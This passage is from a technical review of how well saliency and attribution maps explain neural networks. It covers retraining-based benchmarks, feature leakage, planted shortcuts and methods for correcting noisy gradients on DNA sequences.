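| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
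| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random choice. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did poorly, as the new network was still 65.0 percent accurate on Birdsnap. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random choice by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

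The gradient did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the signed scores, which left pixels with large negative gradients in the picture. When they squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by the size of the gradient alone, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Guided Backpropagation also narrowly beat the random control on all three datasets when only 10 percent of the pixels were removed. Together, these results suggest that large gradients were about as good as chance at finding the informative pixels.

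### What the retrained network can exploit

ROAR judges a map of one network by the accuracy of another, which is trained after the marked inputs are removed. Suppose two parts of every picture carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful map marks that part, but once it is removed, the new network learns to use the other part and accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and expect accuracy to drop sharply later, when the last copy of the information is removed.

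Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how far the data and the model can come apart. Each example has 16 inputs,

$$x = \tfrac{1}{10}\,a z + d\eta + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\epsilon$$

where the sign of $z$ is the label, $\eta$ is noise shared by all the inputs, $\epsilon$ is separate noise, and only four entries of $a$ are nonzero. A ranking that puts the other 12 inputs first ought to fail. Under ROAR it does, because a retrained linear model loses no accuracy until those 12 are gone. Without retraining the accuracy falls early, which Hooker and colleagues count as a mistake of the older test. But the weights of the best linear model are proportional to

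$$a - \frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 0.01}\; d$$

so the model generally gives weight to the 12 inputs as well. It uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Deleting them takes away something the model relies on, so the older test was right about the model and ROAR was right about the data.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map can score better after losing all its information about the network. In their example, an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first. If a network uses the second pixel by mistake, a faithful map marks that pixel for removal. The first pixel remains and still gives the label, so the map gets the worst possible score. A rule that always removes the first pixel, regardless of the network, gets the best possible score.

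The holes themselves can also give away the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, ROAR blanks it out, and the new network learns to read the answer from the position of the blank patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. In terms of mutual information $I$, with $C$ the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after removal,

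$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which the test should measure, and the second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term offsets the second only to the extent that the mask is hard to see in the picture. In the left-or-right example, the surviving pixels contain no information and the mask contains one bit. A blank patch is easy to see, so the last term is zero, the total is one bit, and the new network can classify every image correctly.

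Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes with noisy estimates from the neighbouring pixels, which hides the mask. They found that this method, called ROAD (remove and debias), let them skip the retraining and cut computation by up to 99 percent.

Hiding the mask still leaves a bias towards blurry maps. Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels from photographs of 200 bird species, without using a network to choose them. A retrained network was 71 percent accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28 percent accurate when they formed one random rectangle, because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't guess aaction-sized region such as the bird's head. They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in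 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports a similar gain from smoothing one of its own maps.

This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels. The network may well rely on those objects, but removing any large connected region would also have lowered the accuracy.

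### Comparing the largest gradients with the smallest

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, replace the random control with a comparison inside each map. They keep only the pixels with the largest gradients, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. Then they do the same with the pixels that have the smallest gradients. Let $U$ be a rule for choosing which pixels to keep, and $x^{U(x)}$ the image that remains. The predictive power of the rule is the best accuracy that a network of architecture $M$ can reach on such images:

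$$P_M(U) = \sup_{f \in M}\; \Pr\big[f\big(x^{U(x)}\big) = y\big]$$

DiffROAR is the difference between the two rules when each keeps a fraction $k$ of the pixels:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(k) = P_M(\mathrm{top}_k) - P_M(\mathrm{bottom}_k)$$

Shah and colleagues estimate each term by training new networks. If a network trained on the tenth of the pixels with the largest gradients is 60 percent accurate and one trained on the tenth with the smallest gradients is 65 percent accurate, DiffROAR is −5 points, and the pixels with small gradients are more useful. A random ranking scores zero on average.

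The results differed between datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the gradients of a network with two hidden layers scored above zero at every level. On Fashion MNIST, the gradients of the same kind of network did no better than a random ranking at most levels. The gradients of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, scored below zero whenever $k$ was under about 40 percent. At $k = 20$ percent, DenseNet-121 scored about −5 points, but two other deep networks, Inception v3 and VGG-11, scored about 2 and 1.

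Adversarial training raised the scores. This method trains a network on images that an attack has altered, within a fixed budget, to raise the loss as much as possible. The gradients of networks trained this way scored well above zero on all four datasets, and larger budgets gave higher scores. On SVHN, with 10 percent of the pixels kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the gradients of ordinary networks. The three other architectures rose to about 15 points with 20 percent kept. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the better map describes the adversarially trained network, not the ordinary one.

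DiffROAR still relies on retraining, and Shah and colleagues say its main limitation is the assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the old one. The shape of the masks could also matter. Scattered pixels preserve more of a picture than the same number in one patch, so a map that picks compact regions may be at a disadvantage. Given these limitations, the negative scores alone aren't enough to show whether the gradient misrepresents the network.

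### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, holds a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy on these images, and setting every pixel of the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, which is direct evidence that the predictions do not depend on the null block's contents.

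The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks anyway, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The result held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits at once. Gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them, so the random starting weights do not explain the result.

Shah and colleagues attribute the false highlights to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. In half of the other images, the digit is in the block that is null in this one. The researchers tested this explanation on a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on that version highlighted the digit and left the bottom block dark.

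Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also leaked. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output. It can leak even though blanking the whole null block hardly ever changed a prediction, because a logit can change without changing the predicted class, and rescaling a heatmap for display can make small changes look important.

### Why ordinary training produces leakage

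Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can arise in a simplified version of the task. The smallest case has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label $y$, which is 1 or −1. The other nine are zero, so the last five never carry any information.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is infinitely wide. Earlier mathematical work showed that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. This is the classifier whose lowest score for the correct label, over all the data, is as high as possible for weights of a fixed total size. The proof finds one explicitly. With $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$, it is

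$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{24}}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(1+s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)\Big]$$

Every example has $s = y$, so the output is about 0.20 when the label is 1 and about −0.20 when it is −1. The function depends on the input only through the sum $s$, so its gradient is equal for the first five inputs and zero for the last five. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …), where only $x_1$ carries the label, the map gives $x_2$ to $x_5$ the same score as $x_1$.

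The general theorem covers inputs made of $d$ blocks of several numbers each, with a small amount of noise. The label appears in one of the first $d/2$ blocks. The theorem guarantees only that there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same nonzero size in each of those blocks and is zero in the rest. But in an experiment, an ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units also weighted the label's five possible positions equally.

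A network could avoid leakage by using a separate detector for each position:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\Big]$$

This network also classifies every example correctly, and at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …) only $x_1$ has a nonzero gradient. Nothing in ordinary training favors it. With weights of the same total size as those of $f$, its output on the data is only about 0.03, because nine of its ten units output zero on any given example.

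Adversarial training gives a reason to prefer $g$ to $f$. Suppose an attack subtracts 0.35 from every input, so that the first five become (0.65, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35). Their sum is −0.75, so $f$ now predicts the wrong label. The detectors in $g$ ignore small values, so $g$ gives 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75, which is still right. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier like $g$, but could not prove it. In their experiment with attacks of size 0.35, the trained network's gradient singled out the input that carried the label.

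The gradient is still a correct derivative when leakage occurs. Raising $x_2$ slightly would raise $s$, and drawing part of a digit in the null block might well change the logit. But this doesn't show that the current value of $x_2$ or the current contents of the null block contributed to the prediction. In the ten-input example, gradient × input avoids this error because $x_2$ to $x_5$ are zero. In BlockMNIST, the null block contains a bright pattern, so multiplying by the input leaves the highlights on that pattern in place.

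Randomisation tests cannot detect this failure. The gradient of $f$ consists entirely of trained weights, so it would change if the weights were randomised or the network were trained on shuffled labels. The map therefore passes both tests, even though it marks four inputs that played no part in the prediction. Finding the error requires knowing where the evidence was in this image. Leakage appeared in networks that had simply been trained on the task, so the failure does not require a specially constructed function, as the impossibility theorem for complete methods does.

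### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant a misleading signal in the training data and check whether the maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a photograph of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network told sky from bamboo with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

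Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 kinds of map with two versions of the right answer, using SSIM on 190 images. The first version was a plain mask that put all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Against this mask, the gradient scored 0.62 and Integrated Gradients 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best under ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. The second version weighted the mask by the method's own map of the empty background, and every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. They conclude that the maps do identify the background. But the high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a method that marked the same arbitrary parts of the sky in both maps would also score high. The near-zero scores could also come from maps that correctly concentrate on a few patches of sky, since such maps look unlike an even mask.

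*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a similar signal and found yet another ranking. In one example, Integrated Gradients marked both the object and the background, while a version that averaged squared scores over noisy copies of the image marked the blue sky.

In the 2020 study, 54 people used saliency maps to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for a sound network were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a network that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the network.

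The people in that study could see the planted background in every picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help when nobody knows which spurious signal to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the signal. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85 percent switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10 percent did for every signal and class.

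They then compared maps in three ways, again with SSIM:

- Maps from the spurious network for images with the signal, against a mask of the signal. High similarity means that the method can reveal a signal the user already suspects.
- Maps from the spurious and the normal network for images without the signal. High similarity means that a user who has only such images gets no warning.
- Maps from the spurious and the normal network for images with the signal. High similarity means that the method may raise a false alarm about a sound network.

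The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation could reveal the tag and the stripes to a user who already knew about them, but were less effective at revealing the blur. They also tended to raise false alarms, and none could reliably reveal an unknown signal when the images didn't contain it. Even a faithful map could fail in this last case, because a network that uses tags when they are present may rely on the bones in an X-ray without a tag, and the map would then show the bones.

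The false alarms are more troubling because they suggest that a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network relies on it. Adding the tag to other images and counting the changed predictions tests for that reliance directly, and Adebayo and colleagues originally sorted their networks this way.

In a further study, they showed 200 people explanations from a dog-breed classifier and warned only some of them about possible misleading signals. SmoothGrad did not help people detect the problem, even when they had been warned. The only method that helped was one that tests a concept chosen by the user, and it helped only people who had been warned, and only when the signals were visible.

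### High scores by a different route

A map whose top pixels control the output may still misdescribe how the network reached its original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025) demonstrate this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* for the insertion test, the reverse of the deletion test. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in order of their score and averages the probability of the predicted class along the way. They searched directly for the map that scores best on this test. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, their optimised map scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM and 0.257 for the gradient.

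The optimised maps were fragmented and noisy. When the researchers applied the same optimisation to an entirely black image, every network they tried predicted the requested class at least 92.8 percent of the time. The optimisation was creating patterns in the mask that led to the requested class, as an adversarial attack does, so a high score did not require evidence from the photograph.

To find out whether the score came from the network's usual computation, Zhang and McMillan looked at the channels, or feature maps, near the top of the network. For each photograph they switched off the channel whose loss hurt the prediction most, then the next, until the class probability had fallen by half. They repeated the insertion test with this set $S$ of channels switched off and calculated

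$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

where $A$ is the original insertion score and $A_{-S}$ is the new one. If a map's score falls from 0.50 to 0.20, $\rho$ is 0.4, and most of the score depended on those channels. For the optimised maps, $\rho$ was 0.79 on VGG-16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50. For the established methods in the main comparison, including Grad-CAM, it was between 0.36 and 0.46. Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores nearly unchanged, so the size of the intervention does not explain the drop.

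They also added a constraint that blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the intact photograph. With the strictest version, $\rho$ fell to 0.36 and 0.42, and the insertion score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.849 to 0.590, which is still above Grad-CAM's score. Switching channels off can itself put a network into an unnatural state. Zhang and McMillan use $\rho$ only to rank methods, not to certify them.

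The result is a reason not to trust the insertion score alone. It isn't evidence against ordinary maps, which nobody optimised for that score. Insertion and deletion scores also disagree on ordinary maps, which is another reason not to rely on either one alone. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of all the methods and the worst insertion score, on both networks. Deleting small, scattered groups of pixels from a photograph can quickly ruin a prediction, but inserting the same pixels on a black background gives the network little to recognise.

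## What goes wrong when gradients are taken on DNA sequences?

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a DNA base cannot change slightly. With one-hot input, the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one of the four numbers that encode a base, and no mutation makes such a change. The gradient can still be computed because the network accepts any four numbers, but part of what it measures has no counterpart in any DNA sequence.

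### Directions that no sequence can test

The four numbers that encode a position are never negative and always add up to 1. Points that meet both conditions form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Real bases sit at its corners. Every training and test sequence lies on the simplex, so the data don't determine how the network should behave off it. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, argue that this undetermined behavior adds random noise to the gradient.

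It is easy to build a network with this problem. Take any network $f$ and add a term for one position:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The bracket is zero for every DNA sequence, so both networks make the same predictions. But all four derivatives at that position rise by $c$, which can be any number. Srinivas and Fleuret got a similar effect by adding the same function to every logit, but that only works in networks with several classes. The extra term here also works with a single yes-or-no output.

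Ordinary networks contain such terms. A first-layer filter has four weights for each position it covers, one per base. Adding 1 to all four weights at one position and subtracting 1 from the filter's bias changes the filter's gradient but not its response to any sequence, because each sequence has only one base at that position. The random weights at the start of training include arbitrary shifts like this, and removing them would not improve the fit to the data. This fits a finding by Majdandzic and colleagues that larger random starting weights led to larger gradient components pointing off the simplex.

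### Subtracting the mean

Their remedy is to remove the part of the gradient that points away from the simplex. Let $G = (G_A, G_C, G_G, G_T)$ be the gradient at one position. The direction perpendicular to the simplex is the unit vector $n = \tfrac12(1, 1, 1, 1)$, so the unwanted part is

$$(G \cdot n)\,n = (\mu, \mu, \mu, \mu), \qquad \mu = \tfrac14\,(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)$$

The correction therefore subtracts the mean of the four derivatives from each of them. The angle $\alpha$ between the gradient and the simplex shows how much this removes:

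$$\sin\alpha = \frac{|G \cdot n|}{\lVert G \rVert}$$

Suppose the gradient is (3.0, 2.6, 2.4, 2.0) for A, C, G and T. Its mean is 2.5. The perpendicular part has length 5.0 and the whole gradient has length 5.05, so the angle is about 82 degrees. Subtracting the mean gives the corrected gradient, (0.5, 0.1, −0.1, −0.5).

If the sequence has an A at this position, gradient × input gives it a score of 3.0 before the correction and 0.5 after it, so the A shrinks to a sixth of its height when the map is drawn as letters. But the predicted effect of changing the A to a T is −1.0 either way (2.0 − 3.0 before the correction, −0.5 − 0.5 after it), because the mean cancels in the difference. The correction therefore matters for plotting the score of the observed base, but not for using the gradient to compare two bases. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need it either, since it runs the network only on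 real sequences.

For any gradient, the corrected score is also three quarters of the average drop in output that the gradient predicts for changing the base to each of the other three. In the example, the predicted drops for changing the A to C, G or T are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.67, and the corrected score is 0.5.

These predictions still rely on a slope. The data lie only at the corners of the simplex, so they don't determine the slope along the edge from A to T or the slope off the simplex. The correction removes a component of the gradient that no substitution could reveal, but it can't make the remaining slope a reliable predictor of the effect of a whole substitution.

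### How much the correction helps

To measure the benefit, Majdandzic and colleagues used 20,000 synthetic sequences of 200 bases with known motifs planted in them. Sequences in the positive class contained three to five motifs drawn from those of five transcription factors. Motifs for the other class came from a pool that included 100 background motifs. They used four convolutional networks, a shallow and a deep design, each with two kinds of first layer, and trained each network 50 times from different random weights.

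Large angles were common. For comparison, the last column below shows the shares expected if the gradient pointed in a random direction in four dimensions.

| Angle to the simplex | Share of positions in a map | Share for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30° | about 20–40% | 39% |
| Over 45° | about 10–20% | 18% |
| Over 60° | about 5–15% | 6% |

These shares are not far from what chance would produce, though Majdandzic and colleagues describe the learned functions as largely aligned with the simplex. Many of the positions are probably background, where the gradient is small and its direction means little. The researchers note that large angles often occur at positions with low scores, where the correction has no noticeable effect. Networks trained on ChIP-seq data, which record where a protein binds in cells, had similar shares.

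On the synthetic sequences, the correction consistently improved saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over several baselines. Improvement was measured in three ways. One was the cosine similarity between the map and the planted motifs, written as base probabilities minus 0.25. These target values sum to zero at every position, just as corrected gradients do, so removing the mean leaves the gradient's dot product with the target unchanged and can only shorten the gradient. A positive cosine similarity therefore cannot fall. The other two measures test whether the observed bases inside motifs score higher than those outside. The correction is not guaranteed to improve these measures, so the gains on them are better evidence that it removes noise.

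For real data there was no known answer, so the evidence is mostly visual. The researchers looked at networks for ChIP-seq data, networks that predict accessibility along a stretch of DNA, *DeepSTARR*, which predicts the activity of fly enhancers, and *Basset*, which predicts accessible DNA in 161 human cell types and tissues. Uncorrected maps often had spurious scores inside the motifs and right beside them, and the correction tended to outline the motifs more cleanly. But for several of these networks, the researchers chose examples with large angles and a compelling improvement, so the pictures show that the correction can help but don't establish how often it does.

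The researchers state other limits of the correction. Its effect can be subtle even where the angle is large, and is largest where all four derivatives have the same sign, as in the worked example. It does not remove noise from other sources. They rarely saw it make a map look worse, and since it takes one line of code, they recommend always applying it.

### The baseline and the output

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and the obvious one for one-hot input is all zeros, which is not a DNA sequence. Along the path from zeros to the sequence, the four numbers at each position sum to less than 1 until the very end, so the method collects almost all its gradients off the simplex. A shuffled copy of the sequence avoids this, because any mixture of two sequences sums to 1 at every position. If the sequence has an A where the shuffled copy has a T, the position's total score is the average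 of $G_A - G_T$ along the path. The mean gradient across the four bases cancels in this difference, but not if the user keeps only the entry for the observed base.

The baseline also changes what the scores refer to. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, which applies the method to the splicing of RNA, describes the baseline as a stand-in for human counterfactual intuition, in which people blame a difference on whatever is present in one case and absent in the other. For DNA there are several reasonable kinds of absence. Consider again the network that computes the logit $20g - 10$ from the GC content $g$ of a 200-base sequence. For a sequence with 60 percent G and C, Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

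| Baseline | Each G or C | Each A or T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.10 | 0 | 12 |
| A quarter of each base | 0.05 | −0.05 | 2 |
| Average over many shuffled copies | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |

The total is zero for the shuffled copies because shuffling preserves GC content, so the network gives each copy the same logit as the original. A biologist looking for motifs may want this, since it sets aside whatever the sequence's composition contributes. Someone checking for shortcuts would not, because the network relies on composition alone. The middle row is also exactly what the mean correction gives for this network. For an observed base $o$,

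$$\sum_a \left(x_a - \tfrac14\right) G_a = G_o - \mu$$

so correcting gradient × input amounts to choosing a baseline with a quarter of each base.

Taking a gradient also requires a single output. Many newer networks predict a profile, meaning a value for every base or short bin along the sequence, so the user must first reduce the profile to one number. Nagai and colleagues warn that the choice of number can strongly affect the map. Majdandzic and colleagues used the mean of the predicted profile for their accessibility networks. Suppose a profile has two positions with predicted values $5 - 2x$ and $5 + 2x$, so that increasing the input $x$ moves signal from the first to the second. The mean is always 5, so its gradient is zero, even though the gradients of the two values are −2 and 2. A map of the mean will therefore miss a feature that shifts the signal without changing its total. Nagai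 and colleagues describe one remedy, a tool called PISA that makes a separate map for each position of the profile. This avoids the choice but leaves the user with many more maps to read.

### Accurate networks with unreliable maps

Much of the noise comes not from the simplex but from benign overfitting, in which a flexible network fits accidental details of its training data and still predicts new data well. Fitting these details makes the learned function rough. Like the ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret considered, this roughness hardly affects the predictions but can change the gradient a great deal.

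In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) measured how much the quality of saliency maps varies among accurate networks. They trained 390 networks on synthetic sequences with planted motifs and kept the 327 that ranked a positive sequence above a negative one at least 97 percent of the time. For each network, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the average score of bases inside motifs divided by the average of the ten highest scores outside them. The ratio varied widely and did not correlate with accuracy.

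The table gives average ratios for some of the training methods in networks without batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's signals). Average accuracy by the same ranking measure was between 97.3 and 98.3 percent in every group.

| Training | ReLU first layer | Exponential first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.78 | 1.72 |
| Noise added to the input | 0.94 | 2.49 |
| Mixup | 0.75 | 1.93 |
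| Penalty on large weight matrices | 1.57 | 1.78 |
| Adversarial training | 0.47 | 1.15 |

A ratio below 1 means that the highest-scoring background bases score above the typical motif base. A standard network with a ReLU first layer usually had a ratio below 1, so someone who chose the tallest letters in its saliency map would often choose background.

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two sequences and their labels. An average of two one-hot sequences still adds up to 1 at every position, so mixup of inputs only produces data on the simplex, although Majdandzic and colleagues suggest it as a way to control behaviour off the simplex. Random noise moves the inputs off the simplex. The networks trained with noise had the higher ratios, as this argument would predict, though the difference was small with a ReLU first layer.

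More surprisingly, adversarial training lowered the ratio with both kinds of first layer. *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (2019) proposed that robustness to small changes indicates how good a network's gradient maps are, and Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training made gradients much more informative on images. The ratio may have fallen here because the attacks changed each input number by at most 0.05. A change that small can be realistic in a photograph, but a mutation changes two of the numbers by 1.

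With real data nobody knows where the background is, so nobody can compute this ratio. As a substitute, the researchers proposed measuring how consistent the maps are across many sequences, since motifs recur and noise should not. One version collects the six-base words that occur in the top-scoring tenth of positions and compares their frequencies $p_k$ with the frequencies $q_k$ in the sequences as a whole:

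$$\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The sum is zero if the highlighted words are a fair sample of all words, and it grows as the map concentrates on a few of them. The sum tracked the signal-to-noise ratio only loosely. Standard networks with an exponential first layer scored 0.55 and had a ratio of 1.72, while ReLU networks with the penalty on weights scored 1.34 and had a lower ratio, 1.57. A second version, which groups positions by the pattern of their scores instead of their letters, was more sensitive. The researchers acknowledge that either measure can give a higher score to a network that has learned a few motifs well than to one that has learned many. High consistency also doesn't show whether a network has learned a motif or an artefact of the assay. The sequence preferences of the DNase I enzyme recur throughout the genome, so a network that had learned them would score well.

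### Changing the first layer

*Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) introduced the exponential first layer in the table. It replaced the ReLU after the first set of filters with $e^z$ and kept ReLUs in the later layers. A filter response of 4 counts four times as much as a response of 1 with a ReLU, but about 20 times as much with the exponential. If a filter responded to background sequence, the exponential would amplify that noise beyond what the later layers could correct. Training therefore favours filters that respond strongly to a whole motif and weakly to everything else.

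On synthetic sequences, networks with exponential first layers were about as accurate as those with ReLUs but had clearly better saliency maps. Their in silico mutagenesis maps were also better. Those maps use only real sequences, so the improvement can't come solely from better behaviour off the simplex. The exponential networks must have learned a different function, one whose responses to actual mutations follow the motifs more closely. So some of the noise in the ReLU networks' maps correctly reflected those networks' responses to background mutations.

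### Penalising implausible maps

Retraining a network can test its saliency maps even when no one knows which bases matter. If two networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, highlight different bases in the same sequence, at most one of the maps can be a full account of the biology, though each may still be right about its own network. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje found that maps of standard genomic networks varied in this way and often missed motifs (*Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, 2020).

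They changed the training objective to discourage it. An attribution prior is a penalty, added to the usual training loss, for maps that look implausible. Theirs treats the row of scores along a sequence as a sum of waves, which is what a Fourier transform computes. Motifs are at least six or seven bases long, so scores that jump up and down over shorter distances are probably noise. If $\hat m_i$ is the share of the map's wave content at frequency $i$, the penalty is

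$$L_p = 1 - \sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i$$

where the weight $w_i$ is 1 up to a cutoff frequency and declines above it. A map with 60 percent of its content below the cutoff, and the rest at frequencies with a weight of 0.5, gets a penalty of 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. The penalty doesn't depend on where the motifs are or how many there are.

The researchers trained networks on binding data for several transcription factors and on accessibility data, with 30 random initialisations for each condition in the accuracy comparison. They computed the penalty from input gradients but judged the results with DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT, using shuffled baselines that preserve the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of bases. Maps from different initialisations became more similar in all eight comparisons, by 6 to 63 percent on their measure. The best test accuracy also rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points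 in the networks that give a yes-or-no answer.

Smoother maps alone would prove little, since the training objective directly rewards smoothness. Synthetic sequences with planted motifs provide a stronger test. In a network trained to recognise the motif of the protein SPI1, the share of the total score inside the planted motifs rose from 22 to 66 percent. The gains on real data were smaller and had exceptions. In two of the yes-or-no tasks, high scores matched experimentally located binding regions slightly less well by one measure. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to secondary motifs that lie outside those regions but still help the prediction.

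Simpler penalties involved a trade-off between accuracy and map quality. Penalising large weights improved accuracy more than the Fourier prior did, but made the maps worse than those of a network with no penalty. Priors that rewarded smooth or sparse maps at first matched the Fourier prior on map quality but reduced accuracy. Once the researchers had tuned these priors to recover the accuracy, the maps were little or no better than with no penalty.

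The Fourier prior also made networks rely less on GC content. In simulated data where the positive sequences had up to four percentage points more G and C in the background, networks trained with the prior largely ignored the difference. A network that uses GC content gives scores to single letters scattered along the sequence, and the prior penalises such a map. This protects against the shortcut in the GC example, but the prior would discourage the network from using composition just as strongly if composition really did affect the cell. Because the prior builds in the assumption that biology works through motifs, maps from a network trained with it are weak evidence for that assumption.

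### Averaging over networks

One can also train several networks and average their maps, without changing how each network learns. Differentiation is linear, so the averaged map is exactly the gradient of the ensemble's average prediction. If the spurious scores in $n$ networks are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging ten networks reduces the noise to about a third. *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022) traces the instability of importance scores to randomness in the design and training of networks, which averaging can reduce.

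Running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one, so Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, used a method called distillation. They trained a single "student" network to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble of ten, including how much the ten disagreed. On fly enhancers and human regulatory sequences, the students' maps were closer to the ensemble's average map than ordinarily trained networks' maps were, and they varied less from one student to another. They were still more consistent after all the maps were rescaled to remove differences in overall size. The students were not trained on the ensemble's maps, so the improvement suggests that they learned a smoother function.

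Closeness to the ensemble is a limited standard, though. Zhou and colleagues assume that the ensemble's average map best reflects the biology, but using it as the reference favors a student trained to imitate the ensemble. Majdandzic and colleagues similarly used the average of 50 networks as a proxy for the truth on ChIP-seq data. Averaging removes only errors that differ between networks. If all ten networks in Zhou and colleagues' ensemble have learned to use GC content because it helps them predict the training data, the average map will show GC content more clearly and consistently than any single map does.

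## Do attribution maps find the motifs that drive a prediction?

Because a motif is a pattern that recurs in many sequences and an attribution map covers only one, biologists compute maps for thousands of sequences to find motifs. They then cut out the high-scoring stretches, group similar ones and compare each group with a database of known motifs. Every step can introduce errors, and finding a known motif this way doesn't by itself show that the network relied on it.

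### From scores to motifs

Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a program that carries out most of these steps. They wrote it because a picture of a single convolutional filter may show only part of a motif.

TF-MoDISco works best when given both the score of each base in the sequence and hypothetical scores, which estimate what the other three bases would have scored in the same position. With gradient × input, the hypothetical score for each base is the derivative for that base. These estimates are good only if a mutation would leave the gradient roughly unchanged.

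The program adds up the ordinary scores in a short window that slides along each sequence. The user can supply maps of shuffled sequences to show how high a window can score by chance. Otherwise the program estimates this by fitting a curve to the low scores, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. It then takes the highest-scoring window in a sequence, widens it on both sides, discards other windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeats until no window above the chance-based threshold is left. The resulting stretches are called seqlets.

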